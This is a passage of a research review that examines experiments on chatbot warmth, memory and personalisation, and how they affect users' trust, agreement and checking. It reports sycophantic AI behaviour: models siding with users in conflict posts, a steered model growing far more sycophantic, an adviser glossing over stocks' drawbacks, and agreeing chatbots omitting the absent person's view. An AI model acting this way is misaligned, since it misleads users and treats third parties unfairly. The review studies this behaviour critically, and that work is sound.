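Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. In their account, participants became unsure when other sources contradicted the chatbot's wrong answer, and the warm tone then nudged them towards the chatbot without their noticing. If so, warmth should have less effect when the chatbot is right, because other sources would usually support it.

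The results for right answers don't fit this well. The table gives the estimated effect of the warm chatbot on each outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.05 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreed, all answers together | 0.47 | 1.60 | .077 |
| Chose the right option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | .347 |
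| Chose the right option, all questions together | 0.18 | 1.20 | .225 |

The first p-value is just below the conventional threshold of .05 and the second is just above it, but the two effects are nearly the same size. To show that warmth acts more strongly on wrong answers, the researchers would need to test the difference between the two coefficients. That difference is 0.06, far smaller than the standard error of either one. Their model of all answers together has no term for it, and in that model the overall effect of warmth missed significance. (The pooled estimate can be lower than both of the others because coefficients of this kind depend on what else is in the model.)

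A general tendency to agree with the chatbot explains these figures at least as well. It would increase overreliance when the chatbot is wrong and reduce underreliance when it is right. Participants who trusted chatbots more in general agreed more with both wrong and right answers. So the experiment gives some evidence that warmth makes people agree more, but little evidence that it affects false statements in particular. This distinction makes no difference to someone who receives a false statement about a colleague, but it matters to designers because making a chatbot less warm might lead users to reject more true statements too.

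People agreed more with wrong answers without becoming significantly less accurate. Warmth may have led some of them to switch from one wrong answer to another, since each question had four options and someone who rejected the mosquito could still choose another wrong animal. The estimate for accuracy is also too imprecise to rule out a real drop.

Even the main result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis adjusts for opinions participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers, including how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot and how much they trust chatbots. If warmth changed those opinions, adjusting for them could hide part of its effect or distort it.

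One of the chatbot's wrong answers was also arguable. The question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the chatbot said 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. The researchers counted 2009 as correct, when France officially recognised the right, but they concede that 2000 would be right on a slightly different reading, so participants who agreed with the chatbot were not clearly making a mistake.

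A larger experiment by the same team casts doubt on whether warmth increases agreement at all. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant, which gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts, and decided again. The warm version of the assistant praised participants' questions and added emojis.

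Of the participants who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant, and warmth made no detectable difference. The plain assistant had the largest effect on participants' confidence in the experts, and warmth alone weakened that effect by about 7 points. When the assistant also explained its points in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, warmth no longer weakened the effect.

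The researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent on a serious subject, but they tested neither explanation. The budget question had no right answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than overreliance. The experiment also gave people opinions to weigh instead of facts to look up, which may explain part of the difference from the first experiment. Still, a warm manner does not make every kind of statement more convincing.

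### When friendliness looks insincere

Praise may count against a chatbot that also agrees with everything the user says. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people in the United States discuss driverless cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked for their opinion. Two of its four versions then took the participant's side, stressing the benefits if the participant supported driverless cars and the risks if they were sceptical. The other two continued to present both sides. In each pair, one version was warm and full of compliments, and the other was neutral and professional.

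Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity by saying whether its replies felt artificial or insincere and whether it was pretending to please. These are the average ratings out of 7, where higher means more authentic.

| Tone | Took the participant's side | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Sun and Wang argue that people accept a single friendly signal without much thought, but suspect a motive when they see several together. Participants had also just read a balanced overview, so they could notice when the chatbot stopped being balanced. Twenty-six people who used the complimentary, agreeing version wrote sceptical comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who used the neutral, agreeing version decided that it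 agreed because his arguments were good, not because of its programming, but it had been instructed to take his side whatever he said.

Sun and Wang's finding that the combination lowered trust is indirect. It is based on their estimates of how much each version changed perceived authenticity and how closely authenticity was related to trust, not on a direct comparison of trust scores in the four groups. Participants rated trust and authenticity in the same questionnaire, so people who distrusted the chatbot for some other reason may have rated it as less authentic.

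Participants felt more social presence with the complimentary versions (4.10) than with the neutral ones (3.56), and those who felt more of it trusted the chatbot more. Compliments may therefore also have increased trust by increasing social presence, so their overall effect on trust could be positive or negative. The effect may also be larger than this experiment could show, because participants barely noticed the difference in tone. On average, they rated the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and praise, and the neutral versions 4.81.

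The results fit reactance theory, which predicts that people resist pressure on their opinions. Participants reported more irritation and fault-finding with the balanced versions (2.75) than with those that took their side (2.09). The balanced versions never told anyone what to think, so people with a firm view may experience even-handedness itself as opposition.

In an exploratory analysis, 73% of participants who began with a positive or negative view kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral, agreeing chatbot, compared with 57% for the neutral, balanced one. Opinions did not change significantly overall. If the pattern is real, a chatbot that agrees with users in a sober tone is more dangerous than one whose flattery they can recognise. Tom, for example, might be more convinced by a chatbot that calmly called his suspicion about his colleague Roe reasonable than by one that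 also praised his powers of observation.

### Whether people check

In the six-question experiment, Yazan and colleagues found no sign that a friendly tone also affects belief by making people less inclined to check. Warmth did not predict whether participants asked the chatbot more questions, consulted another AI tool or opened an ordinary web page.

The differences between people were much larger. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. The subject of the question and the accuracy of the chatbot's answer explained almost none of the variation. Participants who trusted chatbots more were far less likely to open ordinary web pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Follow-up questions are a poor way to check an answer because they rely on the chatbot to correct its own mistakes.

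Participants who checked answers on a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading ones that were common in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them. People who consulted other AI tools chose more right answers, but they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore be due to the kind of person who uses several tools.

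Ordinary users probably check less often than these participants did. Most people who started the survey left after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the browser extension they had to install. Those who stayed knew that the extension was logging their visits, and they had a search button beside every question.

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, report that a friendly persona may encourage users to check sources. At Delft University of Technology, they prepared two versions of a short conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly version used emojis, humour and phrases such as "kinda mixed". The scientific version used statistics and medical terms and named the experts behind its claims. Both versions had three answers, each linking to two source pages, and one answer contained a factual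 error that was not in the sources. Each of the 57 participants read one version and then answered three true-or-false questions, for a small bonus per correct answer.

Two thirds of them (38) opened no links. The friendly group loaded source pages more often, but the persona alone did not predict how many different links people opened. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust, in how often they agreed with the chatbot or in how many questions they got right.

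The effect on clicking depended on health literacy, which is the ability to find, understand and use health information. Participants with high health literacy clicked on sources more with the friendly persona, while those with low health literacy clicked on them more with the scientific one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the scientific persona may have been hard for the second group to follow, and some participants complained of this. Participants with low health literacy may have opened sources to understand the answer rather than to check it.

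These results on clicking are fragile. The Poisson regression had 17 predictors for 57 people, four of whom loaded source pages more than 20 times each. This type of model assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average once the predictors are taken into account. Here the variance was about 16 times the average before any adjustment. When a few people account for most of the clicks, such a model can easily make a chance pattern look significant.

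The agreement measure also had problems. In one version of the conversation, the chatbot put the limit for heavy caffeine use at 600 mg a day instead of the correct 400. When asked whether 500 mg was excessive, a participant who had read this said yes because it was close to 600. The answer was right, so the scoring counted it as a rejection of the chatbot's error, even though the participant had relied on that error.

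### When a persona changes the advice

In the experiments so far, researchers kept the facts or arguments largely the same and changed how the chatbot presented them. In ordinary use, a persona may also change what the chatbot includes. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) compared two AI advisers, both running on a small Llama model. They instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open but not very conscientious, and the other to be conscientious and anxious but not very extroverted, agreeable or open.

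Thirty-one people played investors with preferences that the researchers had written for them. Each tried both advisers, discussed four stocks with each, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them. The researchers compared this ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

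where d is the difference between a stock's positions in the two rankings and n is the number of stocks. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. With four stocks, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. The average was only 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one, so neither helped much. The results table does not mark the gap between the two as statistically significant.

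Participants were nevertheless more willing to use the extroverted adviser (rated 5.46 out of 7) than the conscientious one (4.89; p = .005). The advisers' wording may explain why the extroverted one was more popular but less useful. It used more positive words, and Takayanagi and colleagues observed that it focused on a stock's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser was more balanced, but some participants thought it sounded less confident.

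The abstract also reports that people felt more emotional trust in the extroverted adviser. Among all participants, the difference was small and could easily be chance (5.15 against 5.04, p = .600). It was statistically significant only among those whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034). The researchers compared the advisers on seven ratings in each group, so one false positive among the fourteen comparisons would not be surprising. Competence ratings hardly differed in either group.

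Yazan and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that people trust an extroverted adviser more despite its worse guidance. The safer conclusion is that participants preferred to use an adviser whose guidance was no better and may have been worse. That is still a reason to worry about what chatbots say about people. A cheerful chatbot that leaves out a stock's drawbacks might also leave out doubts about a rumour, or the faults of someone the user admires, and users might like the answer more as a result.

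### Trust, agreement and clicks

The table shows what a friendly manner did to each kind of outcome.

| Experiment | Stated trust | Agreement or decisions | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, six factual questions | Not compared between versions | More agreement with wrong answers; similar but non-significant effect for right ones | No detectable effect |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | No detectable effect | No detectable effect on decisions; warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive | Not measured |
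| Sun and Wang, driverless cars | Indirect effects in both directions | No significant overall change of opinion | Not measured |
| Degachi and colleagues, coffee and the heart | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | Source pages loaded more often, depending on health literacy |
| Takayanagi and colleagues, choosing stocks | Higher emotional trust in one subgroup only | Rankings further from the expert's, but not shown to be significant | Not measured |

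No row shows a clear increase in both trust and agreement. In the flood experiment, participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to end up rejecting the budget it argued against. If the experiment had measured only trust, these participants would have seemed more cautious than the others.

Such conflicts have ordinary explanations. A trust rating covers a whole conversation, while agreement concerns one statement and also depends on what the person already knew or looked up. Someone can find a chatbot likeable and generally reliable and still reject a claim they know is false, such as that mosquitoes eat people. A yes-or-no decision also doesn't capture small changes in confidence. A participant whose confidence in the experts falls from 70 to 63 may well approve the budget both times.

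Clicks are the hardest measure to interpret. A user may open a source because she doubts the answer, finds it interesting or did not understand it. Some of the Delft participants said they mainly use links to go deeper into a subject. One was satisfied with the chatbot partly because it provided links, but had not opened them. More clicks could therefore mean that users believe the answers less or are more interested in them, and users who do not click may be either confident or indifferent.

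Agreement is the most useful of the three measures for studying whether people believe a chatbot's statements, if researchers count it separately for true and false statements. Only the six-question experiment did this with equal numbers of each. It was also the only one to find a significant increase in agreement, so repeating it with more people and more questions would be especially worthwhile. The larger flood experiment is a reason to expect less from that repeat but cannot replace it, because it did not use statements that were true or false.

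### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments asked participants to judge a factual statement about a real person. The questions were about forests, animals, investments, coffee, cars and an imaginary flood barrier. The closest they came was a compliment. In one example from Sun and Wang, the chatbot told a user worried about safety that the concern showed "you are being a responsible consumer", which is a claim about the user's character based on a single message. The researchers asked whether the chatbot seemed sincere, but not whether anyone believed the compliment.

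A friendly manner might matter more for claims about a person's character than for facts about forests, because readers may expect a friendly chatbot to understand people better but not to know more geography. It might also matter less, because readers often have strong feelings about the person that a chatbot's tone will not override. The experiments do not show which guess is right.

The experiments also provide little evidence about statements that a reader cannot check. Participants in the six-question experiment could search for the Champawat tigress and earned £0.10 for a correct answer, but Tom has no web page to consult about Roe and the petty cash. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters most when people are unsure, though their results only weakly support this. If they are right, warmth could affect belief in a private accusation more than belief in a quiz answer.

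These experiments compared fairly friendly chatbots with very friendly ones. Participants in the six-question experiment rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, and the neutral assistants in the flood experiment also scored above the midpoint. A cold chatbot might differ more from both kinds.

Finally, every participant was new to the chatbot. The conversations about driverless cars lasted six minutes on average, the flood experiment typically took twelve minutes, and even the investors spent only about an hour in the laboratory. None of the experiments included a second session. Over several months, a user might tire of the compliments and begin to discount them, or might come to treat the chatbot as a friend and see no need to check what it says.

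## Experiments on memory and personalisation

In two large experiments, researchers had people use a chatbot day after day and gave only some of them a version with memory. Participants could tell the difference, but memory had no detectable effect on how competent, helpful or likeable they found the chatbot. Neither team has reported whether memory made anyone more likely to believe a false statement.

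### Two ways of knowing a user

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. On one day participants discussed someone who drained their energy, and on another they planned a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot started afresh every day. The memory-based chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey-based chatbot received a profile drawn from a questionnaire that all participants had completed beforehand, which covered personality, politics, values, hobbies and recent life events.

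The profile was complete on the first day and never changed, while the memory started empty and grew. The profile described the participant, often in general terms, for example as open-minded. The memory held whatever had come up in conversation, which on these topics would often include one side of a quarrel with a friend or relative. If a chatbot later makes an unfair statement about the user's brother, memory is a more likely source than the profile. The researchers did not check whether the chatbots' statements about friends and relatives were fair.

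Both personalised chatbots had instructions to use personal details without drawing attention to them. For example, if a user liked quiet places, the chatbot was supposed to recommend the library as a good, quiet spot without mentioning the preference. Participants still noticed the personalisation. On a seven-point scale, they rated the memory-based chatbot 0.80 points more personalised than the control, and the survey-based one 0.94 points more.

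### Planned and exploratory tests

Akbulut and colleagues preregistered their main outcomes, which means they published a plan naming what they would test. The plan covered closeness to the chatbot, overreliance on its suggestions, self-disclosure, comfort with asking for advice, and regret about sharing information. Preregistration makes it harder to measure many outcomes and then present whichever came out well as the intended one. The researchers also measured competence, usefulness, willingness to act on advice and several other outcomes, and label those analyses exploratory.

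Testing many outcomes produces false positives, so for the preregistered ones the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the results that count as significant. It ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i for which

p(i) ≤ (i ÷ m) × 0.05

Every result up to that rank counts as significant. If only one of 20 tests looked promising, it would need a p-value of .0025 or less. The corrected p-value is called a q-value, and readers can compare it directly with .05. The exploratory results have uncorrected p-values, so an exploratory p of .03 is much weaker evidence than a q of .03.

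The table shows how each personalised chatbot differed from the control, in points on the rating scale or in number of suggestions.

| Outcome | Memory-based | Survey-based | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, first session | −0.05 (q = .822) | 0.11 (q = .652) | Preregistered |
| Closeness, extra rise per session | 0.03 (q = .652) | −0.02 (q = .668) | Preregistered |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.12 (q = .668) | 0.17 (q = .652) | Preregistered |
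| Regret about sharing | 0.08 (q = .652) | 0.14 (q = .288) | Preregistered |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.48 (p = .027) | 0.28 (p = .196) | Exploratory |
| Competence, first session | −0.03 (p = .811) | 0.01 (p = .966) | Exploratory |
| Would act on advice, first session | −0.34 (p = .003) | −0.39 (p < .001) | Exploratory |
| Would act on advice, extra rise per session | 0.02 (p = .450) | 0.05 (p = .046) | Exploratory |

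Only one effect of personalisation remained significant after the correction. After the study, control participants were 0.66 points less comfortable asking an expert for personal advice than asking the chatbot. The gap was 0.30 points smaller for participants who used the survey-based chatbot (q = .030). The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a person, but they did not test this. If confirmed, the result would matter because asking someone else is one of the few ways to check a statement about an acquaintance.

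### Ratings rose in every arm

Participants rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles that overlapped to increasing degrees. In the control arm, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, and ratings of competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14. Ratings in the personalised arms did not rise at a detectably different rate. If users' opinion of a chatbot improved in the week after a company added memory, the company could easily credit the memory, although opinion might have improved just as much without it.

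Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated use. But the topic also changed with each session, apparently in the same order for everyone. Participants began by discussing what makes a healthy relationship and ended by planning a real conversation, and a chatbot may be more useful for planning.

These null results vary in how much they exclude. For competence, the memory-based chatbot's estimate of −0.03 has a standard error of 0.14, so

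95% interval = −0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.14 = −0.30 to 0.24

The competence scale had eleven steps, and the data fit poorly with a difference of a third of a step or more in either direction. But this estimate covers only the first session, when the memory was still empty. It rules out a sizeable early effect of the chatbot's instructions but doesn't show what happened once the chatbot had something to remember.

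An effect of memory itself should appear as a steeper rise over the later sessions. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session in the control arm and by a further 0.03 in the memory arm (standard error 0.03, interval roughly −0.03 to 0.09). Memory may therefore have had any effect from slightly slowing the growth of closeness to speeding it up by more than half. The experiment had about 330 people per arm instead of the planned 380.

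### The paperclip test

After the last session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected $0.10 for each use that was physically possible, and another $2 if every use on their list was possible. They could open a window containing 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were sensible, such as resetting a router, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured overreliance by counting how many of the impossible suggestions each person copied.

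People who had used the memory-based chatbot copied on average 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group. The 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.51, so an increase of even one suggestion in ten is unlikely. Chatbot users also copied 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions, a small effect (d = 0.17, where d is the difference divided by a standard deviation).

Memory appeared to make people more willing to accept good suggestions but not bad ones, which is what a designer would want. However, the p-value of .027 was not corrected for the many exploratory tests. The researchers also did not test whether the effects on good and bad suggestions differ, and with standard errors of about 0.2 each, they may not.

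The paperclip test also does not directly measure whether users believe what a chatbot says about their lives. Everyone saw the same prepared list, which did not draw on anyone's memory or profile, so the test could show only whether an attitude formed over five days of conversation carried over to an unrelated task. Some of the "impossible" uses are also possible. A magnetised paperclip works as a compass needle, and people do pick locks with paperclips, so a participant who copied those suggestions may have known they would work.

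### Less willingness to take advice, before any memory

The clearest difference in how people responded to the chatbot's advice appeared on the first day. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they would act on the advice they had just received. Those with the memory-based chatbot scored 0.34 points lower than the control group (d = −0.35), and those with the survey-based chatbot scored 0.39 points lower (d = −0.41).

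Akbulut and colleagues suggest in their discussion that this may be reactance to a chatbot that seems to know its user too soon. That cannot explain the result in the memory arm, because on the first day there were no earlier sessions to remember. However, the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the memory-based chatbot had the same personalisation instructions as the survey-based one. These told the model that it knew a great deal about the user and that very few of its replies should be generic. A model with those instructions but no information about the user might guess or presume too much. The personalised instructions, as printed, also told the model to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, which the control instructions did not.

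The memory arm therefore serves as an unplanned control for the survey arm. On the first day, both chatbots had much the same instructions, but only the survey-based one had information about the user. Their effects differ by 0.05 points, less than half of either effect's standard error, so the instructions probably account for most of the drop in the survey arm too.

The effect sizes also look larger than they would under a more common definition. The researchers divided each difference by the variation left after their model accounted for each person's general level and trend. Adding back the variation between people, using the variances they report, reduces the effect sizes from −0.35 and −0.41 to about −0.23 and −0.26.

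Willingness to act on advice rose by 0.08 points per session in the control arm. If being remembered made people readier to take advice, willingness should have risen faster in the memory arm as the summaries grew longer. It rose only 0.02 points per session faster there, a difference that could easily be chance.

Memory may have had more effect on what participants told the chatbot. A language model counted the separate pieces of personal information in the conversations. This count rose by 0.156 per session in the control arm and by an additional 0.096 per session in the memory arm (p = .011, exploratory). The additional information was mainly opinions and personal experiences. Participants in the memory arm did not report deeper or more intimate conversations than the control group. If this finding holds, a chatbot with memory collects more of the opinions that can later slant its answers,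 and users may not notice that they are supplying them.

### Four weeks with memory

Five days may be too short for a user to feel known. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial in which about 2,000 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half discussed government policy.

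The researchers varied memory and friendliness separately. They changed friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. The five settings ran from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which included humour, claims to have feelings and signs of personal interest in the user. About half the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them. For the rest, every conversation started afresh.

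The table compares the effects of the two features on scales from 0 to 100. The friendliness column gives the difference between the relationship-seeking settings and the cold ones.

| Rating | Effect of friendliness | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | No detectable effect |
| Likeable | +5.44 | No detectable effect |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | No detectable effect |
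| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +2.98 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +4.53 |

Memory shifted participants towards seeing the chatbot as a "friend", but did not change how appealing they found it. This shift was about a fifth as large as the effect of friendliness, with an interval of 0.47 to 5.50 points, and on average participants still saw the chatbot as more of a tool. Seeing a chatbot as a friend does not necessarily make people regard it more highly as a source, since the friendlier versions in this trial did not seem more helpful.

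Participants' helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. When Kirk and colleagues tested the steered model for sycophancy, its average score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the friendliest. Both settings were more extreme than any in the trial, but participants probably still gave similar helpfulness ratings to chatbots that differed considerably in how readily they would agree with a mistaken user.

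Participants noticed the memory. When asked each week whether the chatbot seemed to remember their earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot had none. Friendliness also made chatbots seem more personalised. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions scored 13.2 points higher on this measure.

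Sumida (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, reports a related pattern among 24 people who each had ten sessions with a chatbot that had memory. How well they thought the chatbot remembered them depended partly on how they had felt about it beforehand. The sample is small, but this finding and the larger trial are together a reason for caution about surveys that correlate perceived personalisation with trust, because people who already like a chatbot may credit it with a better memory.

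### Repeated use without feedback

The two trials seem to give conflicting results on repeated use. The DeepMind participants felt closer to their chatbot with every session, whereas in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sense of being connected and understood fell by 1.70 points a week. Both results could be right, because Kirk and colleagues took their first weekly measurement on the fifth day, when the DeepMind trial ended. Closeness may grow during the first few conversations and then fade. Ratings of helpfulness are harder to reconcile. They were broadly stable over the four weeks, and in emotional conversations, which were most like DeepMind's, they declined relative to political ones. The trials used different chatbots, and the one in the four-week trial was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024.

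A user may grow more comfortable with a chatbot without learning how accurate it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience teaches people when to rely on an AI assistant. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to test how much influence the assistant still had.

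When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned quickly. A consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time, and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded participants 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

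These conversations took place in a single sitting, and the assistants argued for a fixed position, which ordinary chatbots don't usually do. But the lack of feedback is realistic for many statements about people. Tom, the user who suspects his colleague Roe of theft, will probably never find out whether what his chatbot says about Roe is true. Months of use may make the chatbot familiar without giving Tom a better idea of whether to believe it about Roe.

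### Does being remembered breed trust?

Designers often expect that adapting a chatbot to its user will increase trust. Westhäußer and colleagues cite earlier research to support this idea, and they built their user profiles partly on that basis. Their own pilot study provides little evidence either way. Seven people tried the chatbot, and four lasted the full five days. All four valued its ability to recall earlier conversations, although three found its answers long and generic. The study did not include a version without memory for comparison.

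The research on persuasion that Akbulut and colleagues review is also divided. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to a person's data had only a small effect, while Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive.

The two long trials are better evidence about memory, and they count against it having a large, general effect on how people rate a chatbot. One lasted only five days, which may be too short for an effect to appear. The other lasted four weeks, but its participants rated helpfulness and liking, not their trust in what the chatbot said. Some people have now used a chatbot with memory for more than two years, far longer than either trial.

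The type of conversation may matter more than its length. A user can judge advice about a difficult conversation by her own sense of the people involved, so she doesn't need to trust the chatbot much. But if it tells her that a new neighbour has a criminal record, she has to depend on the chatbot, so anything that makes it seem well informed could have a larger effect.

The DeepMind chatbots also had instructions to keep what they knew in the background. If a chatbot openly mentioned what it remembered, as Tom's might, he could find that answer more believable even if his general opinion of the chatbot stayed the same. The trials measured only general opinions and willingness to take advice.

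Akbulut and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the chatbots' answers, so it is impossible to tell whether the chatbots deserved equal ratings. Wang and colleagues found that giving models a user profile made most models' judgements lean heavily towards the user's preferences. If the survey-based chatbot did the same, participants received more slanted advice and thought it just as competent. If personalisation instead improved the advice, their ratings did not reflect the improvement. Akbulut and colleagues say sycophancy could compound the effects of personalisation and recommend studying the two together.

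### Belief in false statements remains untested

No published experiment appears to have switched a chatbot's memory on and off and measured whether users believed false statements. Kirk and colleagues have some relevant data, which they plan to publish separately. Their participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, in tasks designed to measure its influence on them. The results may show whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive, but a decision about a donation doesn't show whether someone believes a false statement.

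Thaler and Wang (2026) registered the closest design in August 2026, in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, but no results have appeared. They plan to have 1,000 people spend five minutes telling an AI interviewer what they think of Donald Trump's policies on trade and the economy, and where they expect his approval ratings to go. Participants will then estimate the probability that each rating will rise over the next month, and more accurate estimates will give them a better chance of a bonus. A fifth of them will work alone. Most of the others will be randomly assigned an AI assistant that either can or cannot read their interview.

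Thaler and Wang predict that the assistant with memory will lean towards what each participant already believes, and that this will push optimists and pessimists further apart. The danger is the same double counting that Tom risks with his suspicion of Roe. Suppose a participant puts the chance of a rise at 70%, and the assistant, having read her interview, repeats her figure. If she takes this for a second, independent forecast, and 50% is the neutral starting point, she should multiply the odds:

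(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 5.4, which is a probability of about 84%

But the assistant has added no information, so she should have stayed at 70%.

The researchers will also generate the forecast each participant would have received under the opposite memory setting. They can then measure separately how memory changes the chatbot's answer and how people respond to that answer, which neither of the long trials could do. Their comparison of accuracy will be much weaker, because everyone forecasts the same two approval ratings. If both ratings happen to rise, optimistic participants whose assistant repeated their opinion will look well informed.

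## Experiments in which the chatbot makes claims about people

In a few experiments, the chatbot made claims about a person or about an event the participant had seen. People who discussed a quarrel with a chatbot that took their side ended up more certain that they were right than people whose chatbot criticised them, and they trusted the chatbot more. People who watched a film of a robbery came to remember things that were not in it. Participants also seemed to find invented predictions about their own behaviour fairly convincing, at least when the predictions were favourable.

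### Verdicts on a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models side with users. Like Jain and colleagues, they used posts about conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the 2,000 posts. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

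The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 participants each imagined that they had written one of four such posts. In one post, the writer's wife is six weeks pregnant, and the writer announces this to relatives at Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Some participants read GPT-4o's original reply, which said they were not in the wrong. Others read a version, rewritten by GPT-4o to follow the forum's reasoning, that said they were in the wrong.

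In another experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the model to regard the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to regard them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They told both versions to be polite and empathic.

The table shows how ratings differed between the agreeing and the critical replies, with 95% intervals. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

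| Outcome | Imagined conflict, plain wording | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of being in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Performance trust | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

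Performance trust is the belief that the chatbot is capable and dependable, and moral trust is the belief that it is truthful and has integrity. Agreement increased both, although the agreeing model in the second column had instructions to side with every user. Participants didn't seem to notice this. When they wrote about their impressions, 7% of those with the agreeing model described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those with the critical model.

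The effect on willingness to repair the relationship also appeared in participants' messages to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences could come from the agreeing chatbot making people surer, the critical one making them less sure, or both. In the real conflicts, participants rated how right they were at about 4.1 on average after criticism and 5.1 after agreement, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

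No one knows who was right in the real conflicts, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations, and the critical chatbot would have condemned even a blameless user. So the experiment shows that people move towards a chatbot's verdict, but not that they end up with a false one. Real chatbots are closer to the agreeing version. Given the same conversations, unmodified GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions nearly as often as the agreeing model did.

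### The other person in the quarrel

The agreeing model affected the absent person mainly by leaving them out. In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the agreeing model mentioned the absent person less often than the critical model did, and brought up that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. A chatbot can therefore give an unfair picture of someone without saying anything false about them.

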